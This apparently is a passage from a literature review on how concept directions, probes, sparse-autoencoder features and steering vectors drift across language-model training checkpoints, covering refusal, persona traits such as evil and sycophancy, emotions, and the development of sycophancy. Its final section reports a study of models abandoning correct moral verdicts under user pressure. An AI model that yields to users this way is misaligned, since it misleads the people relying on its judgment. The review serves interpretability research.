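Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the output incoherent. Rescaling them to suit the size of the model's activations did not make them control refusal reliably, so length was not the only problem. With directions from about step 100,000 onward, small positive coefficients raised the refusal rate without much incoherence. That step is a rough estimate based on only six checkpoints, but it is close to the step at which frozen directions began to transfer as probes. Directions from the post-trained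 models had a much stronger effect.

These steering results are better evidence than the AUROC scores that directions survive SFT, because a direction that only separated two datasets by their wording would be unlikely to change refusals in a predictable way. The evidence is still indirect because, as Pace and colleagues point out, refusal is a response to harmfulness and not the same thing. At high coefficients the model refused nearly everything, including harmless requests. Steering in the opposite direction lowered refusals only modestly. Some of that asymmetry arises because a baseline of 31% leaves more than twice as much room to rise as to fall. The rest suggests that the model has other triggers for refusal.

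### Persona vectors from early checkpoints

In the closest comparison, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four character traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from checkpoints of the same Olmo 3 7B run and used them unchanged to steer later models.

They asked the model at each checkpoint to continue a short text about a character called Alex, described as having either the trait or its opposite. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or did not show the intended character. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two types of remaining continuations. They steered the model by adding this vector, scaled to a fixed fraction of the typical activation length so that steering strength was comparable between checkpoints. The judge then scored how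 strongly new answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

For three of the traits, usable vectors appeared by step 3,000, or 12.6 billion tokens. Their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining started at about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees, and rose steadily. The paper concludes that vectors from very early checkpoints still steer the fully post-trained model, but its table of trait-score gains on the Instruct model supports a weaker claim.

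| Vector from step | Tokens seen | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12.6 billion | +0.09 | +4.71 | +0.79 |
| 20,000 | 84 billion | +3.37 | +4.12 | +0.05 |
| 99,000 | 415 billion | +2.07 | +7.18 | +1.22 |
| 297,000 | 1.25 trillion | +1.02 | +9.01 | +2.30 |
| 707,000 | 2.97 trillion | +4.79 | +11.09 | +6.31 |
| 1,413,814 | 5.93 trillion | +8.03 | +9.76 | +6.92 |
| Final base model | 6.08 trillion | +11.30 | +7.11 | +9.61 |

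The gain of 0.09 for evil is statistically significant but tiny on a 100-point scale. The same vector raised the score by 9.69 in the step-3,000 model it came from, so it worked there. For impoliteness, the first vector with a significant effect on the Instruct model came from step 707,000, halfway through main pretraining. The early sycophancy vectors were more than half as effective as the final one. None of the three traits shows a threshold near step 80,000.

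These differences are weak evidence against a purely shared drift, which should make old vectors for different traits lose their effect at similar rates. But the traits aren't directly comparable, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered impoliteness at layer 20 and the other two at layer 16, with different strengths. Post-training also changes how readily a model expresses a trait. The evil vector from step 7,000 raised the score by 11.94 in the SFT model but by only 1.35 in the Instruct model. The vector from the final base model weakened proportionally less, from 24.04 to 11.30. Much of the early vector's failure therefore came after SFT, while the harmfulness directions moved most during SFT. A steering vector can stop working because post-training has weakened the model's response to it, even if the direction still reads the trait.

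A second model, Apertus-8B, allows a test with no post-training involved. It is multilingual and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its earliest available checkpoint is at 210 billion. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used vectors from this checkpoint to steer the final base model. The sycophancy vector raised the score by 16.07, compared with 26.25 for the final model's own vector. The impoliteness vector raised it by 11.12, compared with 24.23. The evil vector raised it by only 2.78, compared with 13.96, and the smaller increase was not significant. Vectors for that trait became reliably effective only from about 3 trillion tokens. Even within pretraining, how early a direction becomes reusable depends on the trait.

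The cosine of 0.3 is hard to interpret as drift. The model writes new texts at every checkpoint, so the vector can change because the texts changed. Early models also produce fewer texts that pass the filter, which makes the early vectors noisier. Even at a single checkpoint, the final one of Olmo 3, evil vectors from three kinds of text (descriptions, dialogues and stories) had cosines below 0.5 with one another, although each made the model more evil when tested on the other kinds. A cosine of 0.3 across all of pretraining is not far below that.

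### Frozen probes for other targets

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, froze probes to evaluate checkpoints faster. Benchmarks take a long time because the model has to write out its answers. The team trained probes to predict, from the model's activations on a question, whether it would answer correctly, then used the same probes on later checkpoints. This cut the evaluation time per checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B from about 47 minutes to 3.

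The best probe is a small transformer that reads the activations of every layer. Trained at step 200,000 of Olmo 3, it had an AUROC of 0.76 at that checkpoint and 0.75 at the final one. At step 1,400,000 it scored 0.74, only slightly below the 0.77 of a probe trained there. On Apertus-8B, a probe frozen at step 400,000 scored 0.74 at the last checkpoint, compared with 0.79 for a new one. A second design, which trains small additions to the model's weights, degraded much faster, falling from 0.67 to 0.57 over the same Olmo 3 run.

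Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between activations and correct answers does not depend on the particular weights. That may be too strong, because the probe could largely be measuring how hard a question is, and hard questions tend to stay hard throughout training. One of their tests suggests this. When they added random noise to the weights of the step-800,000 model, its average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe predicted a fall only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe still ranked the questions about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.76.

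The result is also weak evidence about the stability of any single concept direction. A plain linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.58 at step 800,000 and was at or below chance on two sets of mathematics problems, so its direction barely works at its own checkpoint and is not worth testing at others. The transformer probe combines many directions from many layers, so it can keep working while individual directions rotate.

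Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and refitted probes, though during reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. They gave models a list of names, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. They fitted a linear probe on the Olmo 3 7B base model to predict the task paired with that name from the activations, then applied it to checkpoints from a run that trained the model on code with reinforcement learning.

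The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. About half of the frozen probe's loss therefore came from the task becoming harder for any linear probe, and the rest from the old probe no longer fitting the new activations. Without the refitted probe, the whole drop of 0.15 would have looked like a change in the direction. The share due to the harder task is uncertain, because Ravulapalli and Chadha report no clear trend for a refitted probe in another analysis of this run. They also note that the gap between the two probes does not show whether the direction rotated or information was lost.

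## Feature dictionaries trained along a run

Fitting a probe requires choosing a concept in advance and collecting labelled sentences. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of hundreds or many thousands of directions from unlabelled text, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction responds to. By training dictionaries on successive checkpoints of a run, they can follow directions they would not have thought to probe for.

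### Directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder first turns an activation h into a list of feature activations. For feature i,

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds h as a weighted sum:

ĥ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The decoder vector dᵢ is the feature's direction. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the feature activations. Without the penalty, any set of vectors that spans the space would work equally well. The penalty favours reconstructing h from a few features at each token, so the directions tend to match properties of text that can occur separately. To interpret a feature, researchers read the passages on which it is most active.

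Following a feature across checkpoints is harder than following a probe. A probe's labels define the same concept at every checkpoint, but a dictionary has no labels, so researchers need another way to decide whether a feature at step 10,000 and one at step 100,000 are the same. A feature's position in the dictionary is not enough, because dictionaries trained on the same activations with different seeds share only some of their features, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) discusses. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trained separate dictionaries at six checkpoints and compared them as whole populations of features. The studies below link individual features across checkpoints, and their method of linking affects what they can find.

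### Starting each dictionary from the last one

In their method, SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues trained a dictionary on the untrained network with 300 million tokens, then initialized each later checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one through the end of the run. Each later dictionary needed at most 15 million tokens. In an example schedule for Pythia-410M, they used every checkpoint up to step 22,000 and roughly one every 5,000 steps after that. They repeated the analysis on Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters and on two sizes of GPT-2.

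A token-level feature responds to one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature responds to several tokens related to the same concept, such as "authentication" and "getRole()" for user authentication. Many token-level features are already present in the untrained network.

Xu and colleagues describe three phases. During initialisation and warm-up, features respond either to single tokens or to apparent noise. Concept-level features form in the emergent phase, which includes steps 5,000 to 11,000 in their examples. In the convergent phase, both token-level and concept-level features settle. Some features keep the same meaning throughout, while others change. One feature initially responded to "firm" in both "hold firm" and "law firm", but by the end responded only to companies.

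The formation score for a feature is based on the 25 tokens, in context, on which the feature was most active at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, the score is how similar the model's activations for those tokens are to one another, minus the same measure for random tokens. The score was high from the start for token-level features and rose gradually for most concept-level ones.

In Xu and colleagues' main result, the cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its final value was low at first, rose quickly in the emergent phase, and levelled off late. Many directions kept moving after the feature had "formed", meaning that the passages that activated it most already had their final meaning. They show the cosines only as plots. They judged meaning by reading the top passages, so a feature's response to weaker examples could still have been changing when its meaning looked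 settled.

### Does the warm start create continuity?

Starting from the previous dictionary biases the new one towards resembling it. If several dictionaries would reconstruct the new activations equally well, a short dictionary training run will probably end near its starting point. This could account for some of the apparent stability late in the model's training.

The warm start can also make an abrupt change in a direction look gradual. Suppose a direction turns by 60 degrees between two checkpoints and then stays fixed, and each training run closes half of the remaining gap. The dictionary's version would turn by 30, 15 and 7.5 degrees at successive checkpoints. Some of the drift in formed features could come from this lag.

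Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary dictionary on the final checkpoint and found that it had similar reconstruction error and sparsity to the inherited one. Two dictionaries can match on those scores and still contain different directions, so this check does not show that the two found the same features. They also ran the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint, to test whether early features used up capacity that later ones needed, and found the same overall pattern of formation and alignment.

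The backward run is evidence against the catching-up explanation, because a dictionary moving backwards would lag in the opposite direction. False continuity is still possible, since each dictionary inherits from a neighbour. The evidence that directions move is therefore stronger than the evidence that a given feature stays the same throughout.

### Matching separately trained dictionaries

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries independently at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, in four layers of each model. They paired features at neighbouring checkpoints if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

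The analysis focused on "carriers", features whose chain of matches held at four or more of the six checkpoints after initialisation. There were 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder vectors were almost unrelated to the final ones. The vectors moved toward their final directions over the rest of training.

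This supports Xu and colleagues' result with a method that has the opposite bias. Independent dictionaries exaggerate drift, because two of them would disagree somewhat even at the same checkpoint. This noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since the cosines rose steadily under the same training procedure. But it could be large, because Stecher and colleagues trained each dictionary for only 4,000 steps with batches of 64. They also selected the carriers for stable firing, which guarantees some of the stability in meaning. Most features did not last as well as the carriers. In Pythia-160M, even among the quarter of step-1,000 features with the most varied firing patterns, only 43% survived to the end.

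One experiment tested whether the change in direction mattered by putting the carriers' step-1,000 decoder vectors into the final dictionary. This raised the model's loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M. Removing the carriers altogether raised it by 0.90 and 0.52, so using the old directions was no better than leaving the carriers out.

That test is less informative about concepts than it first appears. In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 carriers with unclear meanings, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of text, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the 32 with clearer meanings raised it by only 0.001. The damage from old directions probably also came mostly from features for text encoding.

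### One set of features with many directions

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints together. It reads the same token's activation hₜ at every checkpoint t and combines them into one list of feature activations:

f = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜhₜ + b)

A separate decoder then rebuilds the activation at each checkpoint:

ĥₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

Each feature has one firing pattern shared by all checkpoints, but a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint, because the sparsity penalty shortens the vector where the feature does little to improve the reconstruction.

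A shared feature can have different directions at different checkpoints. Suppose plural nouns shift the activation by (1, 0) at one checkpoint and by (0, 1) at a later one. A feature that equals 1 on plural nouns and 0 elsewhere can reconstruct both shifts exactly, using those two vectors as its decoder vectors. Their cosine is 0, but the crosscoder's loss does not penalize this difference. Rotating the whole activation space at one checkpoint, along with that checkpoint's encoder and decoder, would also leave the loss unchanged.

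The agreement between directions also depends on how the crosscoder is trained. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat version. The proportion of shared features whose decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.9 was 90% in a crosscoder with a standard sparsity penalty and 61% in one that instead kept only the strongest activations in each batch.

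### A turning point near step 1,000

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including all 20 before step 10,000. To check whether the length of a feature's decoder vector measures the feature's strength, they trained probes at each checkpoint to predict whether the feature was active. The probes' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder length, so features with longer decoder vectors tended to be easier to predict.

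Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Most of the second group lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

For these later-forming features in Pythia-160M, directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. They then rotated more slowly, and the final directions remained noticeably similar to those from just after step 1,000. Ge and colleagues show the similarities as a heat map and give no exact cosines. If all directions in the model's 768-dimensional space were equally likely, cosines between them would have a standard deviation of only 0.036, so even a modest similarity can be well above chance.

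Ge and colleagues' choice of which features to plot partly explains the sharp turn. A feature that forms at step 1,000 has a very short decoder vector before then, and the direction of a nearly zero vector means little. The near-perpendicular directions may therefore show that the feature did not yet exist, rather than that an existing concept rotated. The later, slower rotation is better evidence of drift. The method may even understate this drift, because the decoders for all checkpoints were given the same starting values.

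Other evidence supports a large reorganisation at about this time. When He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the rows of the unembedding instead of to activations, 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries showed the most change in the same window, which includes this time. Measures of the raw weights, made without a dictionary, put the largest movement slightly earlier, at steps 256 to 512.

The date of the turning point also helps reconcile Ge and colleagues' findings with those of Stecher and colleagues, who found that directions at step 1,000 were almost unrelated to the final ones. A checkpoint at the turning point may still have mostly the old geometry. Stecher and colleagues' next checkpoint was step 10,000, so they could not see how quickly the directions changed between the two steps.

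### When one concept becomes several features

A crosscoder gives each feature one firing pattern for the whole run, which largely fixes the feature's meaning in advance. If a concept's firing pattern changes, the crosscoder may represent it with a new feature. Ge and colleagues found three features for repeated text, each present during a different part of training. As they enlarged the dictionary from 6,144 to 98,304 features, this concept split into more features, although almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000.

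They report that such splitting is rare and mainly affects features that are active on many tokens. When a feature does split, its concept continues after the feature ends. The choice of checkpoints can also change a feature's apparent history. He and colleagues classified 24% of the features in one unembedding dictionary as fading early, but only 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256.

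### Features that gain and lose importance

A feature can keep its meaning while the model stops relying on it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied this with subject-verb agreement, training a crosscoder with 16,384 features on middle-layer activations from Pythia-1B checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. They chose these checkpoints because accuracy and activations changed sharply early in the run. Accuracy rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed roughly level.

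A feature's indirect effect measures how much it helps the model choose the correct verb. The calculation compares the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the correct one before and after setting the feature to zero. The effect is positive if removing the feature makes the wrong verb relatively more likely. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, then divided each by the total over the three checkpoints:

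RelIE(t) = |IE(t)| / Σₛ |IE(s)|

A relative indirect effect of 1 at one checkpoint means that the feature mattered only there. Equal importance throughout gives one third at each.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The token "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
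| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Of the 100 features with the largest effects, many mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Others mattered at only one of these points, so the model replaced some of the features it used even though its accuracy had levelled off. Few mattered at both 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but not in between, and those were mostly hard to interpret. In general, features for grammatical categories replaced features for particular tokens.

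The first of these checkpoints is at about step 500 and the second at about step 2,000, on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. That reorganisation may account for some of the turnover between them, but it cannot account for the replacements after 4 billion tokens.

In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features also became broader during training. Early features were often specific to one language, such as a feature for the main verb in English. Later, more of the important features worked across languages, particularly languages written in the Latin alphabet. A probe trained only on English could miss this change, because the concept would still be readable in English.

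The relative indirect effect ignores sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5 at each. It also measures importance for only one task, so a feature that loses importance for that task may still be present. It doesn't use the angle between a feature's decoder vectors at different checkpoints, so a feature with equal scores at two checkpoints could have changed direction by any amount. The trained crosscoders are public, so anyone could compute these angles without training new crosscoders.

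### A final dictionary applied to earlier checkpoints

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained one dictionary on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it unchanged to 25 checkpoints. The inputs were about 26,000 exam questions. The dictionary had 512 features, and only one could be active on each question. They used a language model to label the features and kept those whose labels predicted their activity well.

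Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose until step 20,000, fell by 31.8 percentage points by step 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points by step 40,000 and ended above 99%. Sawmya and colleagues interpret this pattern as the emergence of knowledge.

The curve at least partly reflects changes in direction, because a frozen dictionary, like a frozen probe, can miss a concept that the model represents along a different direction. The fall after step 20,000 is hard to explain as lost knowledge, and Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganising its features. The method is especially sensitive to such changes because it allows only one active feature per question. If training shifts all activations towards one feature's encoder direction, that feature can be the active one on nearly every question, even if the model has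 kept the information that the other features captured.

An alignment map could separate the two explanations. Sawmya and colleagues used Procrustes alignment to compare models of different sizes, but they don't describe doing so for the checkpoints. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* showed that in Pythia-70m, a frozen dictionary failed without alignment and worked fairly well with it. The same could be true of the 12-billion-parameter model.

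The differences between subjects are also doubtful. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy had some active features from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business had none until about step 10,000. But the five early subjects had 12 to 29 features each, and the four late ones 3 to 7. When fewer than 3% of all features are active, a subject with only a few features is likely to have none active. The apparent order in which the model learned the subjects may simply reflect how many features each one had.

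### Stable meaning and stable direction

| Method | What links a feature across checkpoints | Meaning | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited dictionaries (Xu and colleagues) | Its position in the dictionary | Can change, and often settles before the end | Keeps drifting until late |
| Matched dictionaries (Stecher and colleagues) | Similar firing patterns | Mostly settled by step 1,000 in the selected features | Nearly unrelated to the final one at step 1,000, then aligns gradually |
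| Crosscoder (Ge and colleagues) | One shared firing pattern | Largely fixed by the method | Changes sharply near step 1,000, then slowly |
| Crosscoder (Bayazit and colleagues) | One shared firing pattern | Largely fixed by the method, while importance changes | Not measured by the relative indirect effect |
| Frozen dictionary (Sawmya and colleagues) | The final encoder | Assumed to match the final label | Cannot be separated from absence of the concept |

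In small Pythia models, features can keep their meaning for much of training while their directions change. Inherited dictionaries tend to understate this movement and independent ones tend to overstate it, but both gave the same result, so the evidence is fairly good. The size of the later drift is much less certain because the reported cosines reflect both movement in the model and noise from training the dictionaries.

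These studies also do not show whether features drift through a shared rotation. Ge and colleagues found that most features turned at about the same time. A rotation of the whole space would produce this pattern, but features could also turn at the same time in unrelated directions. Crosscoders make this easy to test, since a researcher could fit a rotation to half of the decoder vectors at two checkpoints and apply it to the other half. If the rotation also aligned those vectors, most of the drift would be shared.

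Stecher and colleagues predict, but have not tested, that fine-tuning will rotate decoder vectors while preserving what the carriers respond to. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes how to follow crosscoder decoder vectors through a series of training tasks, which would be a suitable way to test this prediction.

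## Steering and behavioural tests at intermediate checkpoints

A probe can read a direction that the model's later layers don't use, so researchers also test directions by steering. If steering works at an intermediate checkpoint, the direction exists there and the model already responds to it. A failure is harder to interpret because the direction may be missing, the model may not respond to it yet, or the steering may be too weak.

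Early in training, a probe can decode a concept from a model's activations before that concept reliably controls the model's behaviour. For example, a probe on Pythia-6.9B could decode subject number before the model reliably chose the matching verb.

### The best probe is often a weak steering vector

The gap persists in finished models. Sadeghi and Becker measured it in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using their family of directions, which ranges from a covariance-adjusted probe to the difference of means. Steering strongly enough in any direction changes the output, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

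For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions between them steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering.

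The gap arises because a good probe gives little weight to coordinates with a large spread, even if the model relies on them. In the earlier example, the class means differ by (1, 1) and training raises the second coordinate's variance from 1 to 4, which turns the best probe from (1, 1) to (1, 0.25). If later layers respond only to the second coordinate, a push of length 1 moves that coordinate by 0.71 along the difference of means but by only 0.24 along the probe.

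The rise in variance alone therefore cuts the probe's steering effect by two thirds but doesn't change the steering effect of the difference of means. So the best direction for reading a concept and the best one for steering it can change differently over the same training run. This is a prediction, since Sadeghi and Becker did not study checkpoints.

They found that probes transfer between models better than steering vectors do. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while a transferred difference-of-means vector kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The steering vector kept a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons, although the mapping between models may have caused some of the loss. Similarly, a probe from an earlier checkpoint might still work on a later one even if a steering vector from the earlier checkpoint has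 weakened.

### Emotion directions in Crystal

The fullest study of when steering starts to work is *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, by She, Li and colleagues (2025). They used Crystal (also called CrystalCoder), the model whose training data switched from about 5% code to 63%. They took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and lightly fine-tuned each one on dialogue, because the base model rarely gave sensible replies and, for example, responded to an insult with a text about a New Zealand band.

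The six emotions were anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. For each emotion, She et al. paired short scenarios that evoke it with scenarios that evoke another. Every prompt ended with a phrase such as "The intensity of anger is:". They recorded the activation at the last token, subtracted one activation in each pair from the other, and took the first principal component of 256 such differences. To measure how well this direction captured the emotion, they computed an alignment score, which is the dot product of the direction with the activations for new scenarios.

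Steering added the emotion's direction, multiplied by the same factor at every checkpoint, to the top ten layers. ChatGPT then rated how strongly each reply expressed the emotion, using a steered reply from CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned final model, as the reference for a score of 10.

Before about 48% of training, the anger direction looked like noise in every layer. After about 68%, its alignment scores exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers, and steering towards anger, previously almost ineffective, quickly began to work. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Surprise, disgust and sadness came later, and the effects of steering towards them were still inconclusive at the end of training. Prompting could make the model express anger earlier in training than steering could.

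In layer 28, the cosine between directions from different checkpoints dropped suddenly near the point where steering began to work, and it tended to drop earlier for emotions that became steerable earlier. She and colleagues conclude that steerability is a distinct ability that emerges as concepts become linearly separable.

### Was anger unsteerable until 68%?

The percentages probably cover only part of the training run. The successive checkpoints that She and colleagues list are at 7.00%, 13.99% and 20.99%. If these are 15,000 steps apart, 100% is about 214,400 steps. Tao and colleagues report 214,387 steps for the code-heavy second phase alone, after a first phase of 79,721 steps. All the checkpoints would then come from the second phase, and the onset at 68% would fall about 77% of the way through the two phases combined, after about 975 billion tokens.

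The late onset has another possible explanation. When the data switched to mostly code, Crystal's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations of everyday scenes, fell from about 71 to 67 and took about 70% of the second phase to recover. Steering towards anger may have started to work as the model recovered its grasp of everyday language. It may also have worked before the switch, and testing the public first-phase checkpoints would show whether it did.

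Other abilities improved at about the same time. In She et al.'s table, the base model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, stayed between 41.6% and 43.2% from 42% to 70% of the way through training, then rose to 45.8% at the next checkpoint. The learning rate was also falling, by a factor of 64 over the second phase.

The onset of steerability may look more abrupt than it was. When She and colleagues steered CrystalChat towards happiness in seven layers, its reply stayed bland, but it became effusive when they used the same multiplier in eleven. If the steering must be strong enough to pass a threshold before the output changes, a gradual increase in the model's sensitivity will look like a sudden new ability. A fixed multiplier also changes the activations by a different proportion when their length changes, which is why Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled their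 vectors.

The scoring and the fine-tuning could also shift the measured onset. Scoring replies against a reference from the final model favours similar replies, so anger that an earlier checkpoint expresses clumsily may score too low. Every measurement comes from a fine-tuned copy of a checkpoint, so the onset may partly reflect when a checkpoint could learn enough from a small amount of dialogue. The amount used is unclear, because a tenth of the listed dialogue data is about 46 million tokens, but the listed settings (260 steps of four 512-token sequences) cover only about half a million.

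### The drop in cosine

Problems with principal components could explain the drop in cosine without any change in the concept. The paper does not describe a step that fixes the component's arbitrary sign. A flip would reverse the sign of the cosine and make the vector push away from anger, which would look like no effect if the unsteered reply contained little anger.

The axis itself could also change. Early in training, the first component explained about as much variance as the next few, so a small change could have put a different one first. Such a swap would explain a sudden drop in cosine similarity better than a direction emerging from noise would, because independent noise directions have cosines near zero from the start.

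Centring may also be a problem. Each difference between paired activations is the average difference, which carries the concept, plus a deviation specific to that pair. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first. If it did so here, the first component would describe how the pairs differ from one another, such as whether anger was contrasted with sadness or happiness. She and colleagues report that difference-of-means vectors can give similar maps of alignment scores, so centring is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

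The early noise is also puzzling because the two prompts in each pair name different emotions just before the token where the activation is read. Even a model with no concept of anger could tell the prompts apart by that word. The alignment scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the model had an emotion concept, both late in training, when they are high, and earlier, when they are low.

Noisy estimates could also make some emotions look both less steerable and less stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that datasets whose vectors steer a model poorly also need more examples before those vectors converge. The noise in these vectors would also lower their cosine similarity between checkpoints.

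*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across model families, steerability correlates with simple measures of how well the two classes separate. The order in which the six emotions became steerable may therefore partly reflect the quality of their scenario pairs.

Steering can work much earlier in pretraining than it did in Crystal. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered Olmo 3 7B towards evil after only 12.6 billion tokens, and the effect was already close to its maximum. They used a difference-of-means vector from the same checkpoint and did not fine-tune the model. However, they could barely steer it towards humour even by the end of pretraining. In both studies, the point at which steering began to work depended on the concept.

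### Correct answers, and a check on Amber

She and her colleagues also steered Crystal towards correct answers on four multiple-choice tests: OpenBookQA, RACE and the easy and challenge versions of ARC. They could measure accuracy on these tests without a judge model. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones, although on both versions of ARC it helped only at the final checkpoint.

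The early losses could come from a noisy direction or from one with the wrong sign. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it would reveal a wrong sign. The prompts are also a problem, because those with correct answers ended by asking for the probability that the statement was true, while those with incorrect answers asked for the probability that it was false. The direction could therefore separate the words "true" and "false" even if the model did not represent which answers were correct.

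She and colleagues also computed alignment scores for the six emotions in a second model, Amber, at every tenth of its training, and found a similar pattern. Amber had no switch to code-heavy data like Crystal's, so the switch is unlikely to explain all of the rise in Crystal's scores. But they show no steering curve for Amber, so this check does not cover when steering starts to work.

In a different design, Qian and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for truthfulness at Amber's halfway checkpoint and used it to steer the finished chat model, AmberChat. This raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.37 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for AmberChat's own direction. A useful direction therefore existed by halfway, though the experiment did not test whether the halfway model would have responded to it. Steering Crystal's final model with its early anger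 directions would similarly test whether those directions were useful, separately from whether the early model could respond to them.

### Which questions make a model give way

Behaviour can also be tracked without using a concept direction. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence, across 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, in 30 open model lineages.

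Each test starts with a short moral account, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai insert a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as the model's first answer. The user then disagrees, challenges the answer or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. They measure yielding as how much more often the model abandons the inserted verdict after disagreement or a challenge than after the neutral remark. The item map gives this effect for each of 240 accounts, on a log-odds scale.

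In Olmo 3 7B, the amount of yielding to a stated opinion jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. The item map followed a different course. To compare maps, Huang and Cai predicted a later model's map from an earlier checkpoint and calculated

I = 1 − SSE(profile + map) / SSE(profile)

where SSE is the sum of squared errors on held-out accounts and the profile is the earlier checkpoint's behaviour without pressure. A value of 0 means that the earlier map adds nothing to the profile, and 1 means that it removes all the remaining error.

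Between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints of the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, the median value was only 0.01 to 0.13. K2-Horizon was an exception, with medians of 0.60 and 0.43 for its two sizes during mid-training, but even its settled map predicted little of the released model's. For Olmo 3 7B, the released models' maps formed mostly in post-training:

| Earlier model used for the prediction | Instruct | Think |
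|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Best model from another post-training route | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Same route, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Same route, after preference training | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Results differed for models that skipped supervised fine-tuning. For five versions of Olmo 3 7B trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, the base model's map gave values from 0.33 to 0.94.

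The item map can change between checkpoints even when the direction is stable. Suppose a model represents pressure to agree along one fixed direction. At one checkpoint, the user's opinion shifts the activation along that direction by 3 units on account A and 1 unit on account B. At the next checkpoint, the shifts are 1 unit on A and 3 on B. The direction and the average shift are the same, but the order of the accounts has reversed. Conversely, rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the layers to match would change every direction but leave the item map unchanged.

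The maps also leave out part of the behaviour. The profile alone explains a median of 71% of the differences between moral accounts in how the models respond to a directly stated opposing opinion. The low values between neighbours concern only the differences the profile doesn't explain, which measurement noise affects more.

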